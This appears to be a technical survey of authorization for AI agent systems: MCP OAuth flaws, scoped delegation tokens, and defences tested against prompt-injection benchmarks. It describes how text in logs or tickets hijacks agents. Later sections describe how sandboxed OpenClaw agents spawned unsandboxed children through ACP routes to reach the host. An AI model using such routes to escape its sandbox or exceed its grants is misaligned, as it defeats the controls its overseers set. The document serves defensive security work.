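The code challenge belongs to a method called PKCE, for Proof Key for Code Exchange. Applications on a user's machine can't keep a permanent secret, because the user or another program could read it. PKCE gives them a fresh secret for each login. The client generates a random verifier and sends only a challenge calculated from it:

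challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is a standard function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When the client later exchanges the code for a token, it must present the verifier, and the authorization server checks that the verifier's hash matches the challenge. A thief who intercepts only the code can't exchange it without the verifier. An older method called "plain" uses the verifier itself as the challenge, so anyone who sees the opening request learns the verifier. A server with the PKCE downgrade flaw accepts the plain method or logins with no challenge.

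PKCE ties the authorization code to the program that started the login. It gives no protection when an attacker starts the login and tricks an employee into finishing it, because the attacker then has the verifier. Stopping that attack requires both strict redirect addresses and an informative consent page.

The ticket server needs access to the employee's account at the upstream help-desk service before it can fetch anything. It sends the browser to that service with its own client ID, and the employee approves. The service returns a code to the ticket server, which exchanges it for an upstream token. Twelve of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested used PKCE in the first login but not in this one, a flaw they call layer inconsistency.

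The ticket server also has to record which of its own clients this upstream login is for. Of the 81 servers with an upstream service, 40 did so by putting information such as the client's redirect address in the upstream state value. That value passes through the browser, where an attacker can change it. Seven servers accepted the returned address without checking it and sent the authorization code there, a flaw called nested context pollution. A server can prevent this by storing the address and sending only a random reference to it.

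An upstream login can also create a confused deputy. The help-desk service receives the ticket server's client ID, whichever client starts the login. If the service has stored an employee's approval of the ticket server from last month, it may skip the consent prompt when an unfamiliar client starts a login today. The ticket server would then apply to that client an approval the employee gave for something else. The Model Context Protocol requires a server with one fixed upstream ID to get the user's consent separately for each client that registered itself.

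**Exchanging the code.** The browser returns to the coordinator's redirect address with a code, the state value and usually the issuer, which identifies the authorization server that ran the login. The client compares the issuer with the one it recorded at the start, then sends the code and the verifier to obtain its token. The code must stop working after one use, or someone with an old code can obtain more tokens, an attack called code replay.

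**Using the token.** The client sends the token in a header with every request, never in the web address. The ticket server has to check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the ticket server. The server a token is issued for is called its audience, and the resource line in the opening request exists for this audience check. Without the check, a malicious tool server that received an employee's token could use it at the company's other servers.

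The same reasoning rules out having the ticket server forward the coordinator's token to the help-desk service, and MCP forbids it. The ticket server has to use the upstream token instead. That token carries the employee's permissions, so the help-desk service can refuse a ticket that this employee may not open, which it could not do with the old key.

The login shows which employee approved the connection, but not whether the employee wanted a particular call. A hijacked model can still direct the coordinator's software to use the token for anything it permits. The software should at least keep the token out of the model's input so that the model can't reveal it.

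### How MCP's rules reached this point

Most of these requirements didn't exist when developers began putting tool servers on the internet. The protocol started as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its authorization rules have changed in every revision since.

| Revision | Main change to authorization | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for network servers | Nothing |
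| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with PKCE | Improvised login schemes; use of intercepted codes |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers name their authorization server; clients name the server they want a token for; servers check the audience | Use of a token at the wrong server |
| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred to dynamic registration | False claims to be a known application |
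| 28 July 2026 | Clients check the issuer; credentials belong to one issuer; dynamic registration deprecated | Codes and credentials going to the wrong authorization server |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records the protocol's first authorization framework, which let a client obtain a token without specifying where it would use it. This gap matters more for agents than for most software because one agent may connect to dozens of tool servers with different owners. In June 2025 the protocol began to require clients to identify the intended server in a resource value, with the stated aim of stopping malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. This protection depends on other people's software because the authorization server has to support the feature. Clients must send the value even if it doesn't.

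The November 2025 change concerned tool servers and agent applications that have no relationship before a user connects them, which is often the case. Dynamic registration gives such a server little reason to believe what the application claims about itself. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change, a metadata document lets the server base trust on the client's domain. But the document can't verify which program is listening at a localhost address, so local applications still depend on the consent page.

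Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the most recent updates, including an issuer check that prevents mix-up attacks. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of a client's authorization servers confuses the client about which server it is dealing with, so the client sends the attacker a code that a legitimate server issued. Using a different redirect address for each authorization server would also prevent this, but the protocol's proposal rejects that approach as impossible with metadata documents and burdensome with dynamic registration.

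The check is still incomplete because authorization servers "should", but need not, include the issuer in their responses. If a server has never advertised support, the client must proceed without the issuer. The maintainers expect to make including it mandatory in a later revision. Until then, a company that chooses its own authorization server can pick one that sends the issuer.

Dynamic registration will also remain available for some time, because the Model Context Protocol's maintainers promise in their release post that deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months. They also say developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which may explain why so many servers implement only part of it.

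Authorization as a whole remains optional in the July 2026 MCP specification, so a tool server can comply with it and still accept calls from anyone. "Supports MCP" on a product page is therefore not evidence that the product authenticates its callers.

### How common the flaws are

Zhou and colleagues first looked for signs of MCP using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't a real tool server, so the count is probably accurate for servers that the search engines index.

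The 40.55% figure for servers without authentication is harder to interpret. The researchers sampled some of these open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations, but also one exposed customer database. The paper doesn't report how many they sampled, so these findings can't be used to estimate how many others hold sensitive data.

The study of OAuth flaws covers a much smaller group. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which the researchers needed because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. From these they removed:

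- 387 duplicates
- 32 that turned out to need no authentication
- 316 behind strict company access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or run properly
- 50 that didn't support dynamic registration after all
- 7 that completed the login without any action by the user

That left 119, or about 5% of the OAuth servers. The researchers connected to each with the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each login from the recording, looked for missing protections, and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. A person checked the consent pages as the browser displayed them. Manual review confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts. The researchers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

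All 119 servers had at least one flaw:

| Where in the login | Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the client | Malicious DCR binding | 114 (95.8%) |
| Opening the login | Client blind trust | 12 (10.1%) |
| Opening the login | Open redirect | 28 (23.5%) |
| Opening the login | Consent page bypass | 72 (60.5%) |
| Opening the login | Weak state | 3 (2.5%) |
| Opening the login and exchanging the code | PKCE downgrade | 81 (68.1%) |
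| Logging in upstream | Layer inconsistency | 12 (10.1%) |
| Logging in upstream | Nested context pollution | 7 (5.9%) |
| Exchanging the code | Code replay | 6 (5.0%) |

The counts in the table add up to 335, although the paper's total is 325. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

How the researchers selected the servers matters far more. The most common flaw is in dynamic registration, which every server in the group had because the selection required it. The 95.8% figure therefore can't be applied to the other 1,310 OAuth servers, which didn't advertise the feature. The group also leaves out servers behind strict company controls, which may be better protected in other respects, and the search engines can't find servers on private networks, such as a support desk's internal ticket server.

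"Flawed" also covers problems of widely varying severity. A consent page that omits the redirect address is a weakness that an attacker would have to combine with another, and malicious registration works only if a user follows a link and approves the login. Other servers already had flaws that could be combined. One that let AI tools create and delete documents had an open redirect and did not require PKCE, which together allowed an attacker to take over an account. The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers for flaws they reported, seven of them for malicious registration.

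OAuth servers outside MCP have many of the same problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68.1% of the MCP servers. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, but it suggests that a long-standing problem with OAuth has carried over to agents and become somewhat worse.

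The paper attributes much of this to how quickly the rules changed. Developers seem to have built enough of the login for clients to connect and left out checks whose absence nobody would notice, such as PKCE, since a login without it still works for honest users. The most valuable repairs are small changes to the authorization server. Restricting redirect addresses at registration would address the flaw in 114 servers, and refusing any login without an S256 challenge would address the one in 81.

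### Checks in each server or at a shared gateway

A company with many tool servers can build these checks into each one or put a gateway in front of them that receives all requests and checks their tokens. The NSA's guide, which predates the July 2026 revision, doesn't directly compare the two options, but much of its advice is relevant to the choice. It criticizes MCP for leaving authentication and much of the token handling to whoever builds the server. It also finds that servers with authentication often don't distinguish between roles, such as users who may read data and users who may delete it. Developers can apply most of its recommendations with ordinary software, including reverse proxies, which are a common kind of gateway.

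Zhou and colleagues' results are a good argument for a gateway. If 119 servers all have flaws in their logins, a company whose teams each write their own login code will probably end up with several broken logins. A gateway gives the company a single login system, which is easier to get right and to update when the rules change again. It can also protect servers whose code the company can't repair, and the NSA notes that many popular tool servers no longer have maintainers.

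The July 2026 revision makes simple gateways more practical. Each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse a refund call from the diagnostics subagent without reading the body. This works only if the server behind the gateway rejects requests whose header and body name different tools. The header doesn't normally contain the amount of the refund or the charge, so the payments server still has to check those.

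A gateway does not protect a tool server if callers can bypass it. If a company had put one in front of UI-TARS's command server, anyone on the network could still have connected directly to the server's port. Tool servers must therefore accept connections only from the gateway, and they should verify its identity with a credential. An internal network address is weak evidence of who is calling, and relying on it left other servers open.

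The gateway can also hide which user made a request. If it checks each employee's token and then calls the ticket server with one powerful key of its own, every request reaches the ticket server from the same caller, with access to everything. The confused deputy problem has then moved to the gateway. MCP's audience rule also prevents the gateway from forwarding a token issued for the gateway itself. It needs a separate token for each server behind it, preferably one that still identifies the employee. The NSA also suggests adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to sensitive messages, which would let a server verify a request that had passed through other software.

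The NSA is more cautious about specialized products. Its guide warns that security proxies that interpret MCP messages "remain limited and are still maturing", and advises companies to be careful about using them with sensitive data. A gateway handles every token, and a flaw in it exposes every server behind it. An ordinary, well-tested reverse proxy that checks tokens and forwards requests may be a better choice than a newer product that also tries to interpret the messages.

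The most sensible division for the support desk is to have a gateway handle logins and reject invalid tokens, while the ticket server and the payments server each verify the credential they receive and apply their own rules about tickets and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation leads to the same arrangement, since neither server relies on an earlier check that it can't confirm. This duplicates some work, but verifying a token takes far less code than running a login.

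Neither arrangement covers a server that nobody knows about, such as a developer's test program that listens on every interface. The NSA recommends that companies scan their own networks for tool servers that are outdated, lack authentication or were never approved. Servers can change ports, so its guide advises repeating the scans regularly and comparing the results to find anything new.

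## Giving each subagent its own limited credentials

An OAuth login gives the coordinator a token that carries one employee's permissions. The coordinator then starts subagents, and each must prove to a tool server that it may act. The easiest solution is to give every subagent a copy of the same token. Dantuluri and Sundi regard this as common practice among agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. The first agent receives one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to subagents and tools, and the model decides which actions are appropriate.

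### What one shared token exposes

Suppose the support desk works this way, with a token that gives access to every ticket and permits a refund of any charge. The diagnostics subagent can search logs without either permission, but a customer who hijacked it through text in those logs could use it to read other people's tickets and refund charges unrelated to its task. The payments server would accept the calls and record them under the employee's name.

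The subagent also has a shell. If its account can read the file that holds the token, one command can copy the token to a computer outside the company. The attacker could use it there until it expired, even if the company had shut down the subagent. MCP's audience rule would limit each token to one tool server, but authorization is optional in MCP. A company with a separate token for each server can also still give all of them to every subagent.

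A better arrangement limits both what a token permits and who can use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards, and its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* recommends both measures for OAuth in general. Several standards can help with one or the other.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

With token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a different one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the request, which can specify the server where the program wants to use the new token and the scope it needs. In the support desk, the coordinator's software would send the employee's token together with one that identifies the billing subagent. The authorization server checks both, applies the company's policy and issues a token for the payments server. Without its signature,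 the new token might look like this:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.shop.example",
 "aud": "https://payments.shop.example/mcp",
 "sub": "employee-17",
 "scope": "refunds:create",
 "exp": 1796465100,
 "act": {"sub": "billing-subagent",
         "act": {"sub": "coordinator"}}}
```

The first "sub" field identifies the employee the agents are working for. The outer "act" field names the current actor, the billing subagent, and the inner one names the coordinator, which acted before it. The "exp" field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026.

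Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token would name only the employee and the payments server couldn't tell that an agent was involved. An authorization server may issue either kind of token, so a company that wants a record of its agents has to configure the server to keep one.

The token exchange standard allows the new token to be narrower than the original but doesn't require it, so the protection depends on the authorization server's policy. The server should authenticate the program that makes the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Cancelling the employee's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it, which is a good reason to make the derived tokens expire within minutes.

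Under the standard, the payments server may base its decision on the employee and the current actor, but it must ignore the record of earlier actors. That record helps investigators afterwards, but if the company discovers that someone has compromised the coordinator, the server can't use it to refuse the refunds that the coordinator requested.

Two proposals address longer delegation chains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent agents that act for users across different kinds of token. Both documents are drafts, so products from different companies may record the same chain differently.

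### Binding a token to its holder

The token above is still a bearer token, so a thief could use it until 10:05. A sender-constrained token works only for the program it was issued to. That program has a private key, which it never sends, and uses it to create signatures that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A server that receives the token also requires the caller to prove, with such a signature, that it has the private key.

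One method uses mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption layer of the web, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS the client presents one too. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues describe the method in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token. The payments server checks this hash against the certificate on the connection and rejects the call if they don't match, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

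Mutual TLS is awkward with a gateway because the encrypted connection ends there, so the payments server behind it doesn't receive the subagent's certificate directly. The gateway can forward the certificate in a header, but according to the IETF, the gateway must remove or overwrite any such header that a caller has added. Otherwise, a caller could insert someone else's certificate.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) puts the proof in the request instead. For every request, the client signs a short statement containing the web address, the HTTP method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server accepts the statement only for a short time and can refuse an identifier it has seen before.

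The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which is a significant limitation for tool calls. In MCP, the body of a refund call contains the amount and the charge, and calls to all of a server's tools normally go to the same address. If an attacker captured a token and an unused proof for a harmless call, the proof would also be valid for a refund call. Tracking identifiers prevents a proof from being used twice, and TLS protects the body in transit, but neither helps if someone has compromised the gateway. Fett and colleagues allow developers to sign additional parts of the request, which is probably worth the extra work for refunds.

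Both methods protect against token theft but do little about a hijacked model, because the subagent's own software attaches the token and signs the proof. They also fail if an attacker obtains the private key along with the token, so the diagnostics subagent's shell should run under an account that can't read the key.

### Identities for running programs

Sender-constrained tokens require every subagent to have a key, and the support desk may start 40 billing subagents in an afternoon. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to workloads (running programs), and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks the machine and the program against preset conditions before it issues an identity, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, so nobody has to put a permanent password in a settings file.

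The identity can be a certificate or a signed token. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. Anyone who steals a workload's private key can impersonate the workload, so SPIRE replaces keys often. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's TAG Security gives their default lifetime as one hour. A subagent that works for two minutes could have a key with a much shorter lifetime.

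SPIFFE identifies the program making a call, but other software must decide what that program may do. Because SPIFFE identifies programs rather than agents, the coordinator and both subagents will normally share one identity if they run inside one program, and a token bound to that identity will work for all three. For the payments server to distinguish them, a company has to run them as separate programs.

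### Tokens that holders can only narrow

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at each handoff. Capability tokens avoid this request by letting the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting the server. Dantuluri and Sundi consider two kinds, macaroons (introduced in 2014) and Biscuit. Any holder can add a restriction, called a caveat, and nobody who receives the narrowed token can remove it.

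Macaroons do this with HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but the code doesn't reveal the key. The issuer has a secret key K and starts the chain, and each new caveat extends it:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. The holder can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key, but would need s₁ to remove the second. The token no longer contains s₁, and nobody can work it out from s₂. The payments server has K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every caveat.

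A server that can verify a macaroon can also create one, because both tasks need the secret key K. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a server can verify tokens without being able to issue them. Both kinds are bearer tokens unless a caveat ties them to a specific holder. The coordinator keeps its broader token when it hands over a narrowed copy, so the caveats don't limit a hijacked coordinator. Software outside the model should choose the caveats, since a hijacked model could leave them out and even one that hasn't been hijacked may choose badly.

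Token exchange is probably the better choice for a single company with its own login service, because the authorization server can refuse a handoff and record it. Macaroons and Biscuit are more attractive when subagents start other subagents very quickly or can't reach the authorization server.

### A refund over two hops

Attenuation means narrowing a grant of authority each time it is passed on. Suppose the employee selects ticket 4182 from a list at 10:00. The support desk could narrow the employee's authority in two steps:

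| Holder | What the holder may do | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Open any ticket; refund any charge | 17:00 |
| Coordinator | Read and update ticket 4182; refund this customer's charges, up to $50 each | 10:30 |
| Billing subagent | Refund charge ch_2207 once, up to $38 | 10:05 |

Ordinary software can work out the coordinator's limits from the ticket the employee selected and the shop's record of the customer. The coordinator's model then proposes the charge and the amount for the billing subagent, and the authorization server checks that both fall within the coordinator's grant. If text in the ticket hijacks the coordinator, the coordinator could choose the wrong charge, but only one belonging to the same customer. A hijacked billing subagent could refund at most $38 on one charge.

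The diagnostics subagent gets no token for tickets or payments. However, a shell doesn't check tokens, so the subagent's account permissions determine which logs it can read.

Ordinary OAuth scopes usually name a kind of action, such as creating refunds. Restricting a token to one charge requires a more detailed grant, which the OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests provides. Enforcing the "once" in the table also requires a server that counts uses, because the token's signature stays valid after the first refund. If the payments server is down until 10:06, the token expires before the refund can go through, and the coordinator has to request a new one. Short lifetimes therefore work best when renewal is automatic.

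### How much frameworks and standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi compare existing standards with eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate to other agents. They derive the requirements from four threats:

- a confused deputy
- a stolen or replayed token
- a prompt injection that leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task
- a compromised subagent with more access than it needs

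These are the standards that, in their judgment, fully meet each requirement:

| Requirement | Standards that fully meet it |
|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a human | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each handoff can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A credential works only for its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OAuth 2.1, OpenID Connect, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
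| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Cancelling a grant takes effect promptly everywhere | None |
| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | None |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

A company therefore has to combine several standards and build some parts itself. The ratings are one reading of the specifications and aren't entirely consistent. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP twice, once giving it partial credit for changing keys and cancelling grants but none for record-keeping, and once doing the reverse.

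The researchers also audited the default settings of three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's July 2026 authorization rules. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model, and calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four threats. MCP's audience rule gave partial protection against stolen tokens, but MCP gave none against the other three threats.

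None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and the audit shows that developers who don't add their own authorization get no protection. Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handoff, it issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. It checks that token on every call, which took about 2.6 microseconds per check. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a caveat, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the broker's security depends on the system that issues identities.

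In 2,000 simulated delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 with a shared bearer token and 1.5 on average with the broker. This difference largely follows from the design, because the simulated tasks needed about 1.5 actions each and the broker permits exactly what the task includes. An environment twice as large would have doubled the apparent improvement without any change to the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that a subagent's reach no longer grows with the system.

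They also report that the broker prevents the confused deputy problem, but it can only block actions outside the grant. A billing subagent that is authorized to refund charge ch_2207 can still refund it when the shop owes the customer nothing.

The tests didn't use a live model, so it isn't clear whether agents could finish real work with such narrow tokens. The actions each task needed were also specified in advance in the simulation, whereas a company would have to work them out for itself. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the broker's code, and their employer sells a product based on the same principles.

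### Keeping track of what a session has done

Narrow tokens don't help when two permitted actions are harmful only in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and send outside email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The support desk has the same problem, since a password from the logs could end up in the coordinator's reply to the customer.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain to deal with this. It records the kinds of action that agents have taken during a session and compares each new action with the record. A grant consists of four sets: resources R, kinds of action A, classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. When an agent with grant 1 hands a task to an agent whose role has grant 2, the new agent receives

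(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

It can do only what both grants allow, and it inherits the prohibitions from both.

The system also gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could cause. In Muruaga's example, a production database scores 0.88, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a shared team document 0.40. Each agent has a ceiling, the highest score it may access, and by default each handoff multiplies that ceiling by 0.7. If the session starts at 1, the first subagent has a ceiling of 0.7 and can't access the database or the customer record. If that subagent starts another, the new one has a ceiling of 0.49 and can still access the document. Actions use up this budget, and what earlier agents have used counts against a new subagent.

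Before each action, software outside the model makes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within the agent's grant and budget, and doesn't complete a prohibited combination.
3. The request belongs to this task, with the current policy and these parameters, so nobody can replay it elsewhere.
4. An action with a high impact has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
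5. The system can record the action. If the store for records is unavailable, the action doesn't go ahead.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

Muruaga proves that a handoff can never increase the damage an agent could do. A second proof shows that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the list X includes at least one necessary pair of actions for every such outcome. The system must also process actions one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents acting at the same moment could each pass a check that doesn't yet include the other's action.

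To test the system, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack messaging tasks, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. InjecAgent, another public benchmark, already includes attack calls.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
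|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system stops data theft because theft takes two steps, reading and sending. Most of the remaining attacks need only one permitted action with harmful arguments, and the system doesn't try to detect harmful arguments. In AgentDojo, 12 of the 18 successful attacks created calendar events during tasks that already allowed that kind of change.

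The result for data theft depends heavily on the list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, because the record doesn't carry over between sessions.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent each test a single agent with tools. The evidence on delegation comes from 99 scenarios that Muruaga designed, each with two to eight handoffs. All of them produced the expected result.

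The protection makes agents less useful. Muruaga tested an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user task and an attack. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human supplied approvals. Completion fell most in banking under the stricter condition, from 68.8% to 50.0%. Muruaga had corrected faulty settings and unworkable rules before these runs, so a company that writes rules for unfamiliar work might see a larger drop at first.

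At the support desk, a rule against reading logs and then replying to a customer would prevent the password leak, but it would also stop the coordinator from answering most tickets about errors. Muruaga allows the purpose declared at the start of a session to lift a particular prohibition. Lifting this one would let the coordinator answer those tickets again, but the password could also leak again.

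### Single-use tokens in AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each tool call the model proposes. In its sample policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to read the balance. The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together. A company that copies this design should include expired tokens when it checks for forbidden combinations. Otherwise, an agent could use one token to read a secret, wait for that token to expire, and then get another to send the secret.

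AgentCap's rule for handoffs is stricter than the broker's in some ways and less flexible in another. A delegated token can't have more uses or a later expiry time than the original, and each handoff must reduce the number of further handoffs allowed. The token must also cover the same action and resource as the original, so a coordinator with permission to refund any charge couldn't give the billing subagent a token for just one charge. AgentCap has to apply that limit when it issues the first token.

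Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every refused request. After two refusals the score is 0.392 and the agent loses write access, and after a third AgentCap puts it in a sandbox. This gives an attacker probing for gaps in the policy few attempts, but an agent that makes disallowed requests by mistake could lose access in the same way.

Unlike Dantuluri and Sundi, Suresh and Gao tested their system with live models:

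| Model and benchmark | Attack success: without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack: without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are weaker evidence than they appear. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy had gaps, such as arguments that no rule covered. Suresh and Gao set the policies before the tests, so the same gaps were presumably there when GPT-5.4 ran, but the attacks didn't lead that model to use them. An attacker with full control of the model could still use those gaps. Muruaga's method of inserting the attack directly is a better test of the assumption that the model is untrusted. Suresh and Gao also ran each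 test only once and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They tested only nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session, all of which AgentCap rejected.

AgentCap seems to reduce task completion less than the Agentic Principal Chain does, but the tests used different models and rules. Both papers compare their system with Progent, an earlier program that applies a policy to each tool call. Muruaga found that Progent, with policies written by hand, blocked every attack and completed about as many tasks as the Agentic Principal Chain. Suresh and Gao had GPT-4o write Progent's policies during the test, and Progent completed 59.64% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. The choice of system may therefore matter less than how carefully someone writes its rules.

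## Keeping a spawned subagent inside its parent's restrictions

Narrow credentials limit what a subagent can do on the payments or ticket server. They don't affect where the subagent runs, which folders it can open or whether its commands need approval. The software that starts the subagent controls those things, usually through settings written long before the task began.

That software should follow an inheritance rule: a child may have no more access than its parent. The parent's model writes the child's task, so anyone who has hijacked the parent can also direct the child. If a sandboxed agent can start a child outside the sandbox, the sandbox only adds one step to an attack. The rule has to cover every kind of restriction on the parent:

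| Restriction | What a child could do without it |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Run programs directly on the host computer |
| Tool list | Use a tool that the operator withheld from the parent |
| File and network access | Open folders or reach servers that the parent can't |
| Approval mode | Act without asking where the parent would have to ask |
| Spawning depth | Start more agents below the level where the chain should end |
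| Number of children | Start agents without limit and run up costs |
| Control over other sessions | Redirect or stop agents that have different tools |

OpenClaw's advisories from March to May 2026 include failures of most of these kinds.

### Sandboxed parents with unsandboxed children

An OpenClaw operator can set up several agents with different settings. When an agent starts a child with the `sessions_spawn` tool, it can have the child run as a different agent. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, OpenClaw didn't apply the parent's sandbox restriction to the child, so a sandboxed session could start a child outside the sandbox by choosing an agent whose sandbox was off.

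This can happen even when both agents' settings are reasonable. Suppose the support desk's diagnostics subagent runs in a sandbox, and the company also has an unsandboxed maintenance agent that installs updates. Text in a log could hijack the diagnostics subagent, which could then start the maintenance agent and give it commands to run. Version 2026.3.1 fixed the flaw. Under the current rule, described in OpenClaw's *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions*, a sandboxed session can't start a target that would run unsandboxed.

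The repair did not cover agents started through ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, which `sessions_spawn` can also use to run an external coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) reports that a sandboxed session could use ACP to start a program on the host. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), this was possible because the code enforced sandbox inheritance for OpenClaw's own subagents but not for agents started through ACP. Version 2026.3.2 refuses any ACP request from a sandboxed session. It also stops suggesting ACP to sandboxed models, which reduces failed attempts but adds no security.

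A third route, the chat command `/acp spawn`, started ACP sessions directly and skipped the new check, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026). This time the developers made both routes call one shared check before an ACP session starts, as the security company Positive Technologies explains in *PT-2026-26500 · Npm · Openclaw*. That is a better repair than a separate check for each route, although a developer who adds a fourth route still has to remember to call the shared check. The check is safest in the code that finally creates the child, because every route has to pass through that code.

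### A test table for starting agents

A table of every combination of parent, way of starting and target would have exposed the ACP gap before the first fix went out. With two possibilities for each, there are eight combinations:

| Parent | Way of starting | Target agent's setting | Where the child would run | Correct result | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | OpenClaw subagent | Sandboxed | Sandbox | Allow | |
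| Sandboxed | OpenClaw subagent | Unsandboxed | Host | Refuse | 2026.3.1 |
| Sandboxed | ACP | Sandboxed | Host | Refuse | 2026.3.2 |
| Sandboxed | ACP | Unsandboxed | Host | Refuse | 2026.3.2 |
| Unsandboxed | OpenClaw subagent | Sandboxed | Sandbox | Allow | |
| Unsandboxed | OpenClaw subagent | Unsandboxed | Host | Allow | |
| Unsandboxed | ACP | Sandboxed | Host | Allow | |
| Unsandboxed | ACP | Unsandboxed | Host | Allow | |

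OpenClaw has to refuse three of the eight cases, but its first fix covered only one. With ACP, the target's setting makes no difference because OpenClaw always runs ACP sessions on the host. A developer who tested only the reported flaw would have seen the first fix work.

The seventh row is consistent with the inheritance rule, since the child gets no more access than its parent. The result could still surprise an operator who had turned on the target's sandbox. A caller that needs a sandboxed child can say so in the request, and OpenClaw will then refuse to use ACP.

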